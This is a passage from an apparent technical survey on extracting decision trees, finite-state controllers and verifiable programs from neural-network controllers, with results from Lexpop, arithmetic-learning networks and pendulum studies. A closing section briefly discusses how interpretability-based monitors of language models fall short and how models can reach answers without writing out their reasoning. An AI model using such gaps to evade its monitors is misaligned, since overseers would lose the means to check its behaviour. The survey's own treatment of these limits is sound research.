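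With memory, the same observation $o_t$ can lead to different actions, so no set of rules on $o_t$ alone can reproduce the network. Rules could test the numbers in the hidden state $h_t$ instead, but those numbers have no agreed meaning. COOL-MC runs networks without memory in every situation, but a verifier can't do this for a network with memory because there are too many possible hidden states. A hidden state of only 15 numbers, stored in 32 bits each, has up to $2^{480}$ possible values, more than $10^{144}$.

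### A controller with two memory states

A finite-state controller replaces the hidden state with one of a fixed number of memory states. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a finite set $N$ of memory states, a starting state $n_0$, a function $\delta(a\mid n,z)$ that gives the probability of each action in memory state $n$ after observation $z$, and a function $\eta(n'\mid n,z)$ that gives the probability of each next memory state.

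The patrol robot needs two memory states, R for "heading right" and L for "heading left". It starts at the left end in R. Each entry in the table gives the move and the next memory state.

| Memory | At the left end | In the middle | At the right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | right, R | right, R | left, L |
| L | right, R | left, L | left, L |

These six if-then rules have no gaps or overlaps, and they work for a corridor of any length. The robot crosses 100 cells in 99 moves. A robot without memory that chose a direction at random in every cell between the ends would need $99^2=9{,}801$ moves on average.

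### Extracting machines from hidden states

Early extraction work used networks that classify strings of symbols, for example by rejecting every string with three 0s in a row. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, turned such a network into a finite-state machine in four steps:

1. Divide the output range of each hidden unit into $q$ equal intervals, which cuts the space of hidden states into boxes.
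2. Start in the box that contains the initial hidden state, feed the network each possible symbol, and record which box it moves to.
3. Repeat this from every new box until no more appear. Each box visited is a state of the machine.
4. Merge states that give the same outputs for all future inputs.

In their worked example, a network with two units and $q=3$ has nine boxes, and the search visits six of them. The extracted machine can be more accurate than the network it came from, because a network's memory becomes less stable as a string gets longer. Omlin and Giles trained 25 networks on 1,000 strings each and tested them on random strings of 1,000 symbols. The networks misclassified 4.59% of these strings, while the smallest extracted machines that fitted the training data misclassified 0.02%.

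Another approach, used by Weiss and colleagues in 2017, learns the machine by querying the network. The learning algorithm tests whether the network accepts particular strings, proposes a machine, and checks whether the two are equivalent. If they disagree on a string, the algorithm uses it to correct the machine. A third approach starts from a tree of recorded examples and merges branches that behave alike. Merrill and Tsilivis used it in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) to extract faithful machines for all seven languages in a standard benchmark.

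Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extended extraction to controllers. They trained a small network to compress the controller's hidden state into a code and then rebuild the state from that code, with each unit of the code limited to −1, 0 or 1. They trained a second network to do the same for the observations. They inserted both networks, called "quantised bottlenecks", into the controller so that its hidden state and observations passed through them, and retrained the controller where necessary to match its original action probabilities. They then ran the new controller and listed the codes and transitions that occurred.

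A code of 64 units has $3^{64}$ possible values, but the Atari controller for Pong used only about 380. Merging equivalent states left a machine with three or four, which kept the network's perfect score of 21. In Breakout, the network scored 773 and the extracted controller scored 423 at best. The player must press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board, and the extracted controller never did. Koul and colleagues traced this to poor reconstruction in rare parts of the game, so a bottleneck, like pruning, can lose a rare but essential rule.

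### Kolen's objection

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1994) that extracted machines can be illusions. Two hidden states are the same memory state only if they lead to the same outputs for all future inputs. Clustering groups hidden states that are close together, but they may not stay close.

One of Kolen's examples is a number between 0 and 1 that doubles at every step and loses its whole-number part. The output is A below 1/3, B between 1/3 and 2/3, and C above 2/3. Starting from 0.3 and 0.301, the outputs match for seven steps. On the eighth, the numbers are 0.8 and 0.056, so the outputs are C and A. If an extraction program puts both starting points in one group, that group leads sometimes to C and sometimes to A, and the extracted machine looks random even though the system is not. Smaller groups only postpone the problem, because starting points a thousand times closer together would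 match for only about ten more steps.

Kolen also showed that the description depends on how the observer divides the states. Suppose someone checks a dot on a spinning wheel at regular intervals and notes whether it is left or right of a line. The notes alternate between runs of "right" and runs of "left", whose lengths differ by at most one. A grammar for wheels of every speed has to match the lengths of the runs, and a finite-state machine can't do this if the runs can be arbitrarily long. If the observer divides the same wheel into three regions instead of two, describing the notes takes an even more powerful kind of grammar.

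Similarly, in Pong, Koul and colleagues' smallest machine reacts to the screen and uses no memory. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2020) describes an unminimised Pong machine whose 383 states form a fixed sequence of actions that never depends on the screen. Both machines score 21. The game was deterministic, so either the time or the screen was enough to choose the action. The two machines would act differently if the ball started somewhere else.

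This objection has good replies when the network performs a finite-state task. Casey (1996) proved in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* that the hidden states of such a network must be organised like the states of the smallest machine for the task. Maass and Orponen (1996) showed in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* that even a tiny amount of noise reduces systems of this general type to the power of finite-state machines. Noise blurs the small differences on which Kolen's doubling example depends.

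Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested the objection in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* by training networks from random initial hidden states on the seven benchmark languages. The starting point had very little effect on the extracted machines. Using too few clusters did produce false randomness, because it put distinct memory states in the same group. In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici used another remedy, grouping hidden states by what they do instead of where they lie.

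These experiments don't settle the question for controllers in general, because a small finite-state machine can recognize each benchmark language exactly. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, describe recurrent networks that learned languages no finite-state machine can process. A finite-state machine extracted from one of these networks must eventually make errors on long inputs.

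Kolen conceded that the objection may not matter if engineers discard the network after extraction and use only the machine.

### Lexpop

Lexpop (Hudák et al., February 2026) takes this approach. It requires a finite POMDP with known probabilities. It trains a recurrent network by reinforcement learning in 256 parallel simulations, then uses one of two methods to extract a finite-state controller from about a million recorded steps.

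The established algorithm Alergia arranges the recorded histories in a tree and merges points from which the network behaves alike, according to a statistical test. In the corridor example, "left end, middle" and "left end, middle, middle" would merge because the robot continues to the right after both. "Right end, middle" would stay separate. If the network behaves like a finite-state controller, Alergia finds an equivalent one given enough data, but engineers can't easily control how large that controller is.

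The other method, which Hudák and colleagues call SIG, trains a second network to imitate the first using a chosen number of memory states. The second network gives each possible next memory state a score. Choosing one outright would provide no gradient for training, so SIG uses a blend:

$$y=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{p+g}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $p$ is the list of scores, $g$ is random noise, and softmax turns the result into positive weights that add up to 1. During training, the temperature $\tau$ falls and the blend approaches a single choice. With three memory states, the weights might be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 early on and almost exactly 1, 0 and 0 at the end. Hudák and colleagues then run the trained network once for every combination of memory state and observation, and write the resulting probabilities into a table, which is the finite-state controller.

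Storm, the probabilistic model checker mentioned earlier, evaluates the result by combining the controller and the model into one Markov chain. Each state of the chain is a pair $(s,n)$ of a system state and a memory state. With $z=O(s)$, the probability of moving to the pair $(s',n')$ is

$$\eta(n'\mid n,z)\sum_a \delta(a\mid n,z)\,T(s'\mid s,a),$$

where $T$ gives the model's transition probabilities. The corridor has $100\times2=200$ pairs. Suppose the robot's wheels slip at 10% of its steps and it stays where it is. From cell 50 in memory state R, it moves to cell 51 with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays, still in R. Each cell therefore takes $1/0.9$ steps on average, and a crossing takes $99/0.9=110$. This is a calculation over all possible runs, so no sampling error remains.

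### How the extracted controllers compare

Hudák and colleagues compared Lexpop with SAYNT, a planner that uses the model directly. SAYNT combines a search over finite-state controllers with an approximate analysis of beliefs, which are probability distributions over the states the system might be in. Each method had about 30 minutes per task. In the table, higher values are better, and those between 0 and 1 are probabilities of reaching a goal. The Lexpop values are averages over ten runs, leaving out the best and worst quarters.

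| Task | Model states | SAYNT | Network, simulated | Alergia | SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 | −48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 | −7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
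| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

SIG's extracted controllers had only three memory states, yet performed within about 5% of the networks. Both versions of Lexpop beat SAYNT on the five largest models and roughly matched it on the maze.

On rocks-16, SIG's result was about 32% worse than SAYNT's. The network was already almost as bad before extraction, so extraction can't be the main cause. Hudák and colleagues point out that SAYNT can make full use of a small model, but this may not fully explain the gap, because Lexpop clearly outperformed SAYNT on a model only about one and a half times as large.

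Verification can also show that a controller performs poorly. Storm calculated that the drone controller reaches its goal with probability 0.58, which means it fails in 42% of runs.

More memory states slow verification because they increase the number of pairs. Alergia's controllers had between 4 and 20 memory states on average, and in the worst case verification took six times as long as with SIG. But too few memory states can hurt performance. In a harder version of the problem, one controller must work for thousands of variants of a model. Lexpop repeatedly finds the variant on which the current controller does worst and adds it to the training. In an obstacle-avoidance task with 7,056 variants, the extracted controllers fell further behind the network as the network improved. The gap disappeared when Hudák and colleagues let the imitating network keep a continuous memory, so the limit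 on memory states had caused it.

A controller with few memory states can still be hard to read. The evade-n17 model has about 158,000 observations, so a table with three memory states can have about 474,000 entries. Storm can evaluate such a table, but nobody could review it by hand. Hudák and colleagues plan to extract programs.

### Why no test length is always enough

Lexpop can evaluate a controller exactly because the controller and the model are both finite. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) studies controllers that work on an unlimited grid. At each step, the controller reads the symbol in its current cell, writes a symbol and moves. The researchers wrote expert controllers for addition, multiplication and running arbitrary Turing machines, which are simple models of computer programs. They then trained networks to imitate the experts' actions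 without showing the networks the experts' internal states.

Some networks learned binary addition from 25 examples with numbers of up to three digits, and then passed every test with numbers of 5,000 digits. One such sum takes about 50 million correct actions in a row. But passing these tests doesn't prove that a network can add numbers of any length. Papazov and colleagues built a faulty adding machine with 14 states that matches the expert on all sums within the training lengths but stops too early on some longer ones.

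It would help to have a procedure that takes two controllers and calculates a safe test length $L$, such that if they agree on every input of up to $L$ symbols, they agree on all inputs. Papazov and colleagues proved that no such procedure exists for controllers on an unlimited grid. Like Schilling and colleagues' undecidability proof for decision trees, theirs relies on Turing's result about whether programs stop:

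1. Take any program and build two controllers from it. Given an input of $k$ symbols, each simulates $k$ steps of the program, and both take exactly the same actions while doing so.
2. If the program stops within those $k$ steps, the controllers finish with different actions. Otherwise they finish with the same one.
3. The two controllers therefore agree on all inputs exactly when the program never stops.
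4. If a procedure could calculate $L$, we could run both controllers on every input of up to $L$ symbols and see whether they agree. Each run ends and there are finitely many inputs, so this would decide whether the program ever stops, which is impossible.

For example, if the program stops after a million steps, the controllers agree on every input of up to 999,999 symbols but differ at 1,000,000.

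The result rules out a general procedure, but a proof may still be possible for a particular pair of controllers. The result also depends on the grid being unlimited. For two ordinary finite-state machines with $m$ and $n$ states that read arbitrary strings, testing every string of up to $m+n$ symbols is enough to decide whether they are equivalent.

### What the proofs cover instead

Papazov and colleagues therefore extracted finite-state machines from their networks and proved that the machines match the experts on every valid input. They used two extraction methods. One groups hidden states that lie within a set distance of each other, and starts again with a smaller distance if a group contains conflicting actions. The other, for networks whose memory updates are probabilities, continues training until the probabilities are almost exactly 0 or 1, then keeps the most probable transition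 and action in each case.

For binary addition, one extracted machine has 22 states, including the stopping state, and the expert has 11. The proof divides the work into 27 phases, such as "propagate a carry", and lists the states that each controller can be in during each phase. Software checks 50 transitions to confirm that both controllers write the same symbol, move the same way and enter a matching phase. A separate argument shows that the phases cover every possible sum. As with an inductive invariant, if the controllers agree at one step, they must also agree at the next, however long the numbers are. The language model GPT-6 Astra wrote eight such proofs, covering binary and decimal arithmetic and the machine that runs other programs, and the researchers verified them.

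Extending these proofs to the original networks requires further assumptions. For the grouping method, we have to assume that no additional run would ever change the extracted machine. Papazov and colleagues added runs one at a time and found that the machine stopped changing at the 23rd of 100 runs for the program-running task, but only at the 1,870th of 2,000 for decimal multiplication. They acknowledge that such a plateau supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.

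The probability method assumes that the network's memory always stays close to a single state and that the error is too small to change any action. After the extra training, the probabilities in the arithmetic networks were within about $1.2\times10^{-7}$ of 0 or 1. That alone isn't enough, because an error of that size at every step could add up to 1 after about 8 million steps, well before the end of a 50-million-step addition. The extracted machine doesn't accumulate errors this way and needs neither assumption, so it is safer to install.

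## What is lost or cannot be translated?

Papazov and colleagues' networks had learned arithmetic so exactly that small finite-state machines could replace them. Most trained controllers are harder to translate. An exact set of rules may be too large to build or check, and the rules may depend on quantities that nobody has defined. A shorter set may perform worse than the network or fail more often when conditions change.

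### The cost of exact rules

A network made of ReLU units computes a linear formula for each pattern of units that are on or off. In principle, anyone can list the patterns and write a rule for each one, but their number can grow very quickly with depth. Consider a layer of two units that computes

$$g(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12).$$

Suppose one layer computes $g$, which rises linearly from 0 to 1 and then falls linearly back to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. This gives two linear pieces. Applying $g$ again in a second layer gives four, and $k$ layers give $2^k$. Suppose a controller pushes left if the last layer's output is at most 0.5 and right otherwise. With one layer, three interval rules describe it: left up to 0.25, right between 0.25 and 0.75, and left from 0.75 onward. With 20 layers, the network has only 40 hidden units, but describing the controller takes 1,048,577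 interval rules.

A short program can describe the same controller, although a list of intervals can't do so compactly. The program repeats one instruction 20 times ("if $x\le0.5$, double $x$; otherwise replace it with $2-2x$") and then compares the result with 0.5. It may still be hard to verify, since the loop has about a million paths.

Training rarely produces anything this regular, and Chang and colleagues showed with exact trees that real controllers can need far fewer rules than the worst case. The last few percent of accuracy can still require many more rules. In the rule lists that *NN2Rules* extracts, the first few rules provide most of the accuracy, but matching the network completely requires the whole of a long list. Some of the methods that El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed add penalties during training so that each unit depends on fewer inputs, which makes the network easier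 to translate.

Researchers have studied the difficulty of extracting rules from neural networks since at least 1996, when Golea published *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying*. Checking rules can be hard even when they are already known. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proved that deciding whether given rules hold for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. A violation is quick to confirm, but no known method can quickly prove in every case that no violation exists.

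The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. For example, a puzzle might have two conditions: at least one of A and B must be true, and at least one must be false. The network has an input between 0 and 1 for each letter. For each condition it computes a number that reaches 1 only if the inputs satisfy that condition, and its output is the sum of these numbers minus 1, or 0 if that is negative. With A at 1 and B at 0, both numbers are 1 and the output is 1. With both inputs at 1, the second number and the output are both 0. The rule "the output is always below 1" therefore holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast method for checking every such rule would also solve all of these puzzles quickly, including those with thousands of letters.

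This is a worst case, and the network verifiers described earlier answer many questions of this kind within minutes. Wurm also found a limit that more computing power cannot remove. If a network's output is a number that varies with the input, such as a force, no finite set of interval rules, linear rules or "at least M of these N conditions" rules can determine it exactly. For example, a network might move a position $x$ by $-0.5x$. The rule "if $x$ is between 0.2 and 0.3, the move is between −0.15 and −0.10" is true of this network, but also of many others. Narrower intervals would exclude some of those networks, but never all of them.

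The theorem covers only rules whose conclusions don't refer to the input. A leaf with the formula $-0.5x$ avoids the problem, and so does a controller that chooses between separate actions, such as left and right. A safety proof may not need the exact output, because knowing that the output stays within a safe range is often enough.

### Networks that contain a tree

Extraction is easier if the network has learned something like a tree and stores the intermediate steps in an accessible form. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, made this precise. The aim is to replace a network $f$ with a simpler model $g$ that has a small error

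$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\,[\,g(x)\ne f(x)\,],$$

where $D$ is the distribution of inputs. This error is 1 minus the fidelity. Unlike a query-only method, the distillation algorithm can read the network's weights.

Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of outputs of the network's hidden units. The main assumption is that for every path or part of a path in the tree, some weighted sum of these outputs equals 1 if $x$ satisfies all the tests along it and 0 otherwise. The weights must also stay below a fixed size. For the two-test cart-pole tree, one such sum would have to equal 1 only when $\theta>0.01$, and another only when both $\theta>0.01$ and $\omega\ge0$. Boix-Adserà calls this assumption the linear representation property and cites many experiments in which trained networks represented important features this way.

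Under this assumption, a network that implicitly computes a tree with $s$ nodes can be turned into an explicit tree of the same size. If the inputs are random yes/no values, this takes time polynomial in $s$ and the number of inputs. The best earlier method, which only queried the network, took slightly more than polynomial time but didn't need the assumption about the hidden units.

The states in a control run are not uniformly random, so the version of the theorem for arbitrary distributions is more relevant. Its running time depends on $2^r$, where $r$ is the tree's depth. That is 1,024 at depth 10 and over a billion at depth 30. The theorem also requires yes/no inputs, so someone would first have to convert continuous variables such as angles into threshold tests.

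Boix-Adserà extracted trees from deep networks that had been trained to learn a tree, and he acknowledges that networks also learn functions no small tree can express. His result shows that a small tree need not be hard to find when one exists, but it gives no reason to expect one in a network trained to walk or drive.

A second theorem concerns the amount of data. If the simpler kind of model can match every network in a class as closely as we like, the number of samples needed for an error of at most $\varepsilon$, with a failure probability of $\delta$, is proportional to

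$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For 99% fidelity with 95% confidence, the theorem's bound is about 300 samples, ignoring the constant factor. That is a small number, but the theorem doesn't provide a fast way to find the simpler model. It also assumes that the inputs keep coming from the same distribution, whereas a tree that controls a system can take it into states the network never visited.

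### Rules need named quantities

Bastani and colleagues' Atari network played Pong from images, but their tree used seven variables that describe the game. Without such variables, even a simple rule becomes unwieldy. An Atari screen is 160 pixels wide, and tests on single pixels don't identify the ball or the paddle. To express "the ball is to the left of the paddle" with such tests, a tree may have to deal with up to 160 × 160 = 25,600 combinations of ball and paddle columns.

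The choice of variables can matter even when the input is not an image. For example, Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees had much lower fidelity without hand-designed quantities.

A network can learn the variables from images, but in Qian and Zhao's Ms. Pac-Man study these were 16 numbers without a clear meaning. Recent work on image networks is more promising. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026), an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, revisits InceptionV1, a well-known image network. Early researchers had found almost no interpretable units in its last layer. After changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, Cammarata considers 99–100% of the units in that layer easy to interpret.

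If this holds up, rules could use such units as variables, with names that people understand. But a name like "ball near the left edge" is based only on the images someone has looked at. It doesn't guarantee that the unit will respond correctly to new images, which a proof about the rules assumes.

The one-variable controller, which moves 0.3 towards the centre at every step, can stay safe even when a detector misreads its position. If the position comes from a camera and every reading is within 0.1 of the true value, the controller can only move the wrong way when it is within 0.1 of the centre, and such a move takes it no further than 0.4 from the centre. Runs that start between −0.2 and 0.5 therefore stay between −0.4 and 0.5, inside the safe range of ±0.6. The same argument shows that these runs stay in the safe range for errors of up to 0.3.

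Image detectors can also make much larger errors. For example, a detector might mistake a reflection for the object and report a position of −0.5 when the true position is 0.5. The controller then moves to 0.8, which is unsafe. If one reading in 1,000 is badly wrong, independently of the others, a run of 200 steps has an 18% chance of containing at least one bad reading, although not every bad reading would cause a failure.

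A diagnostic condition can catch some of these mistakes. The position changes by 0.3 at every step, so if normal errors are at most 0.1, two successive readings can't differ by more than 0.5 unless at least one of them is wrong. The condition doesn't help with the first reading or with a detector that repeats the same mistake.

Verifying the detector itself would require a specification for images. For cart-pole, that might mean defining every image in which the pole leans by 3°, in any light and from any permitted camera position. Equations of motion can't provide this definition. Engineers could verify the detector on images from a simulated camera, but the proof would then depend on how well the simulated camera matches the real one.

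### Lower scores on harder tasks

Ringer and Tokic extracted trees for a half-cheetah and a two-legged walker that kept only 56% and 46% of their teachers' scores, respectively. The walker tree's scores also varied more, with a standard deviation of 1,061 around an average of 1,815. The mountain car tree nearly matched its teacher, scoring −102 to the teacher's −101. A tree for a simulated swimming robot matched its teacher's score of 355, so the gap doesn't affect every robot with joints.

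According to Ringer and Tokic, the likely cause is the limit of 1,024 leaves. If each leaf holds one fixed set of motor commands, the tree can produce at most 1,024 combinations. The half-cheetah has six motors, so even four levels of force per motor would give $4^6=4{,}096$ combinations. A network can vary all six forces smoothly.

A larger tree might close much of the gap, as Bastani and colleagues' far larger half-cheetah tree suggests. But nobody can read a tree with nearly 10,000 nodes, and a verifier would have to handle far more boundaries. Formulas at the leaves could produce smooth forces with fewer rules, but each rule would be harder to interpret.

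### When disagreement improves performance

A tree that often disagrees with its network can still perform better. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a network to prevent overloads in a simulated power grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. The controller can reconnect equipment within a substation to change how power flows, and has 219 actions to choose from.

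Researchers recorded the neural network's actions only in states where at least one power line was above 85% of its limit, then fitted both a 100-leaf decision tree and a forest of 100 trees to those records. Each controller ran for 100 test episodes of up to three weeks, making a decision every five minutes.

| Controller | Same first choice as the network | Episodes completed | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
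| Do nothing | – | 3 | 1,821 |
| Network | – | 37 | 4,530 |
| Decision tree | 78.3% | 59 | 5,584 |
| Forest | 63.3% | 59 | 5,581 |

The tree's action was among the network's top three in 99.9% of test states, so most disagreements were over actions that the network also ranked highly. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest several reasons for the tree's better performance. Training had not fully converged, and the network still chose its actions partly at random, whereas the tree always takes the same action in a given state. If the randomness was the main problem, a network that always took its most probable action might do as well as the tree.

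The forest agreed with the network much less often than the tree did, but the two survived for almost the same total number of steps (472,804 and 472,802). This suggests that they behaved almost identically in most episodes. Two of the 219 actions dominated the recordings, so success in this grid may depend mainly on making one or two changes at the right time. If so, this controller would be unusually easy to compress.

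The network's decisions depended mostly on how heavily the lines were loaded, but the tree mostly tests which equipment is connected where. Of the tree's 20 most important variables, 14 describe connections and only two describe line loads. Operators may find such rules easier to audit because they also think about switching in terms of connections. But Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that the rules may work poorly if the same connections occur under different electrical conditions.

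The tree completed one episode in which it briefly pushed a power line above 120% of its limit. The simulator allows short overloads, so the average reward hardly reflects this loss of safety margin. Dmitruka and Freivalds did not formally verify the tree, and they recommend separate safety checks before anyone uses it on a real grid.

### Runs that never settle

Cyranka and colleagues studied a different kind of loss, in which a simple controller has a good average return but performs terribly on some runs. They first trained one deep network to balance a pendulum and another to swing up a pole that hangs from a cart. A search program then looked for short formulas that reproduced each network's recorded actions. Copying alone worked badly, so they adjusted the numbers in the formulas to increase the return. Before this adjustment, one pendulum formula averaged −1,061, compared with about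 −149 for the network, where 0 is the best possible score. They also trained small networks, with 10 hidden units for the pendulum and 25 for the cart, to imitate the large ones.

Next, they changed the simulator slightly. The pendulum benchmark calculates the new velocity first, then uses it to update the angle. Another standard method updates both the angle and the velocity from their old values. Suppose the pendulum leans 0.1 radians from upright, isn't moving, and gets the strongest push back towards upright. After one step of 0.05 seconds, the first method gives an angle of about 0.089 radians and the second still gives 0.1. Both methods approximate the same pendulum, so a robust controller should work with either.

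The table shows the average returns over 100 episodes.

| Pendulum controller | Original simulator | Other update method |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, adjusted using gradients | −207 | −604 |
| Formula, adjusted by evolutionary search | −165 | −659 |
| Formula from earlier work | −150 | −703 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | −157 | −304 |
| Deep network | −149 | −138 |

The formula from earlier work was almost as good as the deep network in the original simulator but more than five times as bad in the other simulator.

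To find the cause, Cyranka and colleagues used an optimiser to look for starting states with the worst possible results. They were particularly interested in runs that repeat the same cycle forever without reaching the target, like the run in the one-variable example that alternates between 0.1 and −0.2. A simulation can only suggest that such a cycle exists, because rounding errors might produce a false one. They therefore proved the cycles' existence in three steps:

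1. Find a sequence of states that almost returns to its starting point.
2. Use interval arithmetic to calculate a bound $Y$ on a corrected measure of how far the sequence is from being an exact cycle, and a bound $Z$ on the error in the linear approximation used for the correction.
3. If $Z<1$ and $Y/(1-Z)$ is within the region where the bounds hold, there is exactly one true cycle within that distance.

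For example, if $Y=10^{-10}$ and $Z=0.5$, a true cycle lies within $2\times10^{-10}$ of the calculated one.

With the formula from earlier work and steps of 0.01 seconds, the pendulum can keep spinning without ever coming to rest at the top, making a full turn every 202 steps (about two seconds). The formula the researchers adjusted using gradients has an endless cycle even in the simulator it was trained in. They found no stable cycles of this kind for the deep network on the pendulum.

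The paper's worst pendulum run with a formula scored −9,869.6 in 1,000 steps in the original simulator, compared with −426.4 for the deep network. The formula's score is $-\pi^2$ per step, the penalty for hanging straight down without moving. The two formulas that the paper prints for its own controllers both give zero torque in that position, because every term contains either the angular velocity or the sine of the angle, so the pendulum would stay there. But with these formulas the slightest swing would grow, so this run may be less of a problem on a real machine than the endless cycles.

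Cyranka and colleagues conclude that robustness increases with the number of parameters. They prove that individual bad runs exist, but they compare controllers using a search that could have missed other bad runs. Their proof method also doesn't show that nearby runs stay close to a cycle. They infer this because they found the cycles by simulation, but one of their examples follows an unstable cycle for a while and then settles at the target.

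The results for the second task, the cart, don't fit the conclusion very well. The experiments used two update methods and two step sizes. The deep network had the best worst-case score in three of the four settings, but in the other it scored −396,075, while the formula scored −11,204. The small network did worse than the formula in two settings, and in one of them it scored −2.7 million, while the formula scored −41,447. These scores include a penalty for speed, and the search ignored the rule that ends an episode when the cart leaves the track. Some of the largest penalties may therefore come from carts that had already left the track.

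Two tasks, one with two state variables and the other with four, are too few to support a general conclusion. None of the controllers was a decision tree, and other studies suggest the opposite conclusion. For example, Verma and colleagues' short racing programs generalized to new tracks better than the network they imitated.

One advantage of simple controllers is that their faults are easier to prove. Cyranka and colleagues could rigorously calculate the scores of bad runs on the cart task for the formulas, but not for the deep network, where the intervals grew too much as they passed through layers of 400 and 300 units. Even a formula with a good average return needs a proof, and engineers should repeat it for every update method and step size that might matter. If the real machine moves continuously, a proof in continuous time would be better still.

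### Very large models

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) and Michaud and colleagues (2024) proposed extracting verifiable code from trained models. Doing this for a language model with billions of parameters would require a far more complete explanation of the model than anyone has produced.

Hilton (2026), in *AlgZoo*, describes how difficult it is to fully understand even tiny networks. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center trained models with 8 to 1,408 parameters on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The largest model they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 but did not succeed.

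That model has 16 hidden units and reads ten numbers, one at a time. Each unit can be on or off at each step, so there are up to $2^{160}$ on/off patterns, or about $10^{48}$. A few lines of code could do the same task by tracking the two largest numbers so far. Engineers could install that code in place of the network, but the code wouldn't show where the network makes mistakes.

Under Hilton's demanding definition, an explanation must provide an estimate of the model's accuracy that follows from the weights, without running the model on examples. If the model chooses between ten positions, "10%" is such an estimate, but a very crude one. For the model with 432 parameters, Hilton would consider it a major breakthrough to produce an estimate as accurate as random testing with the same computing power, and a full explanation would be harder still.

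Interpretability teams at two leading laboratories have moved away from trying to explain models completely. Google DeepMind's team announced this change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to break models down into understandable parts and describe how these interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on this, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

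Rules taken from the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers could leave out part of what determines the answer, since models can solve some problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

Cammarata's essay proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most units in models with up to trillions of parameters. A companion study of language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that individual units are active only part of the time, and that short descriptions can capture what they do and help predict when they will respond.

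These findings are compatible with Hilton's failure because they meet a lower standard. People may describe every unit in a network correctly in most cases and still be unable to calculate what the units do together. A monitor can be useful if its descriptions are usually right, but a proof needs a condition for each unit that holds for every permitted input, or at least a bound on how wrong the description can be.

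Large language models can still write verifiable controllers, as Siboni and colleagues' steel-mill programs showed. Nobody needs to translate the models themselves, because proofs about the programs don't depend on how the models work.
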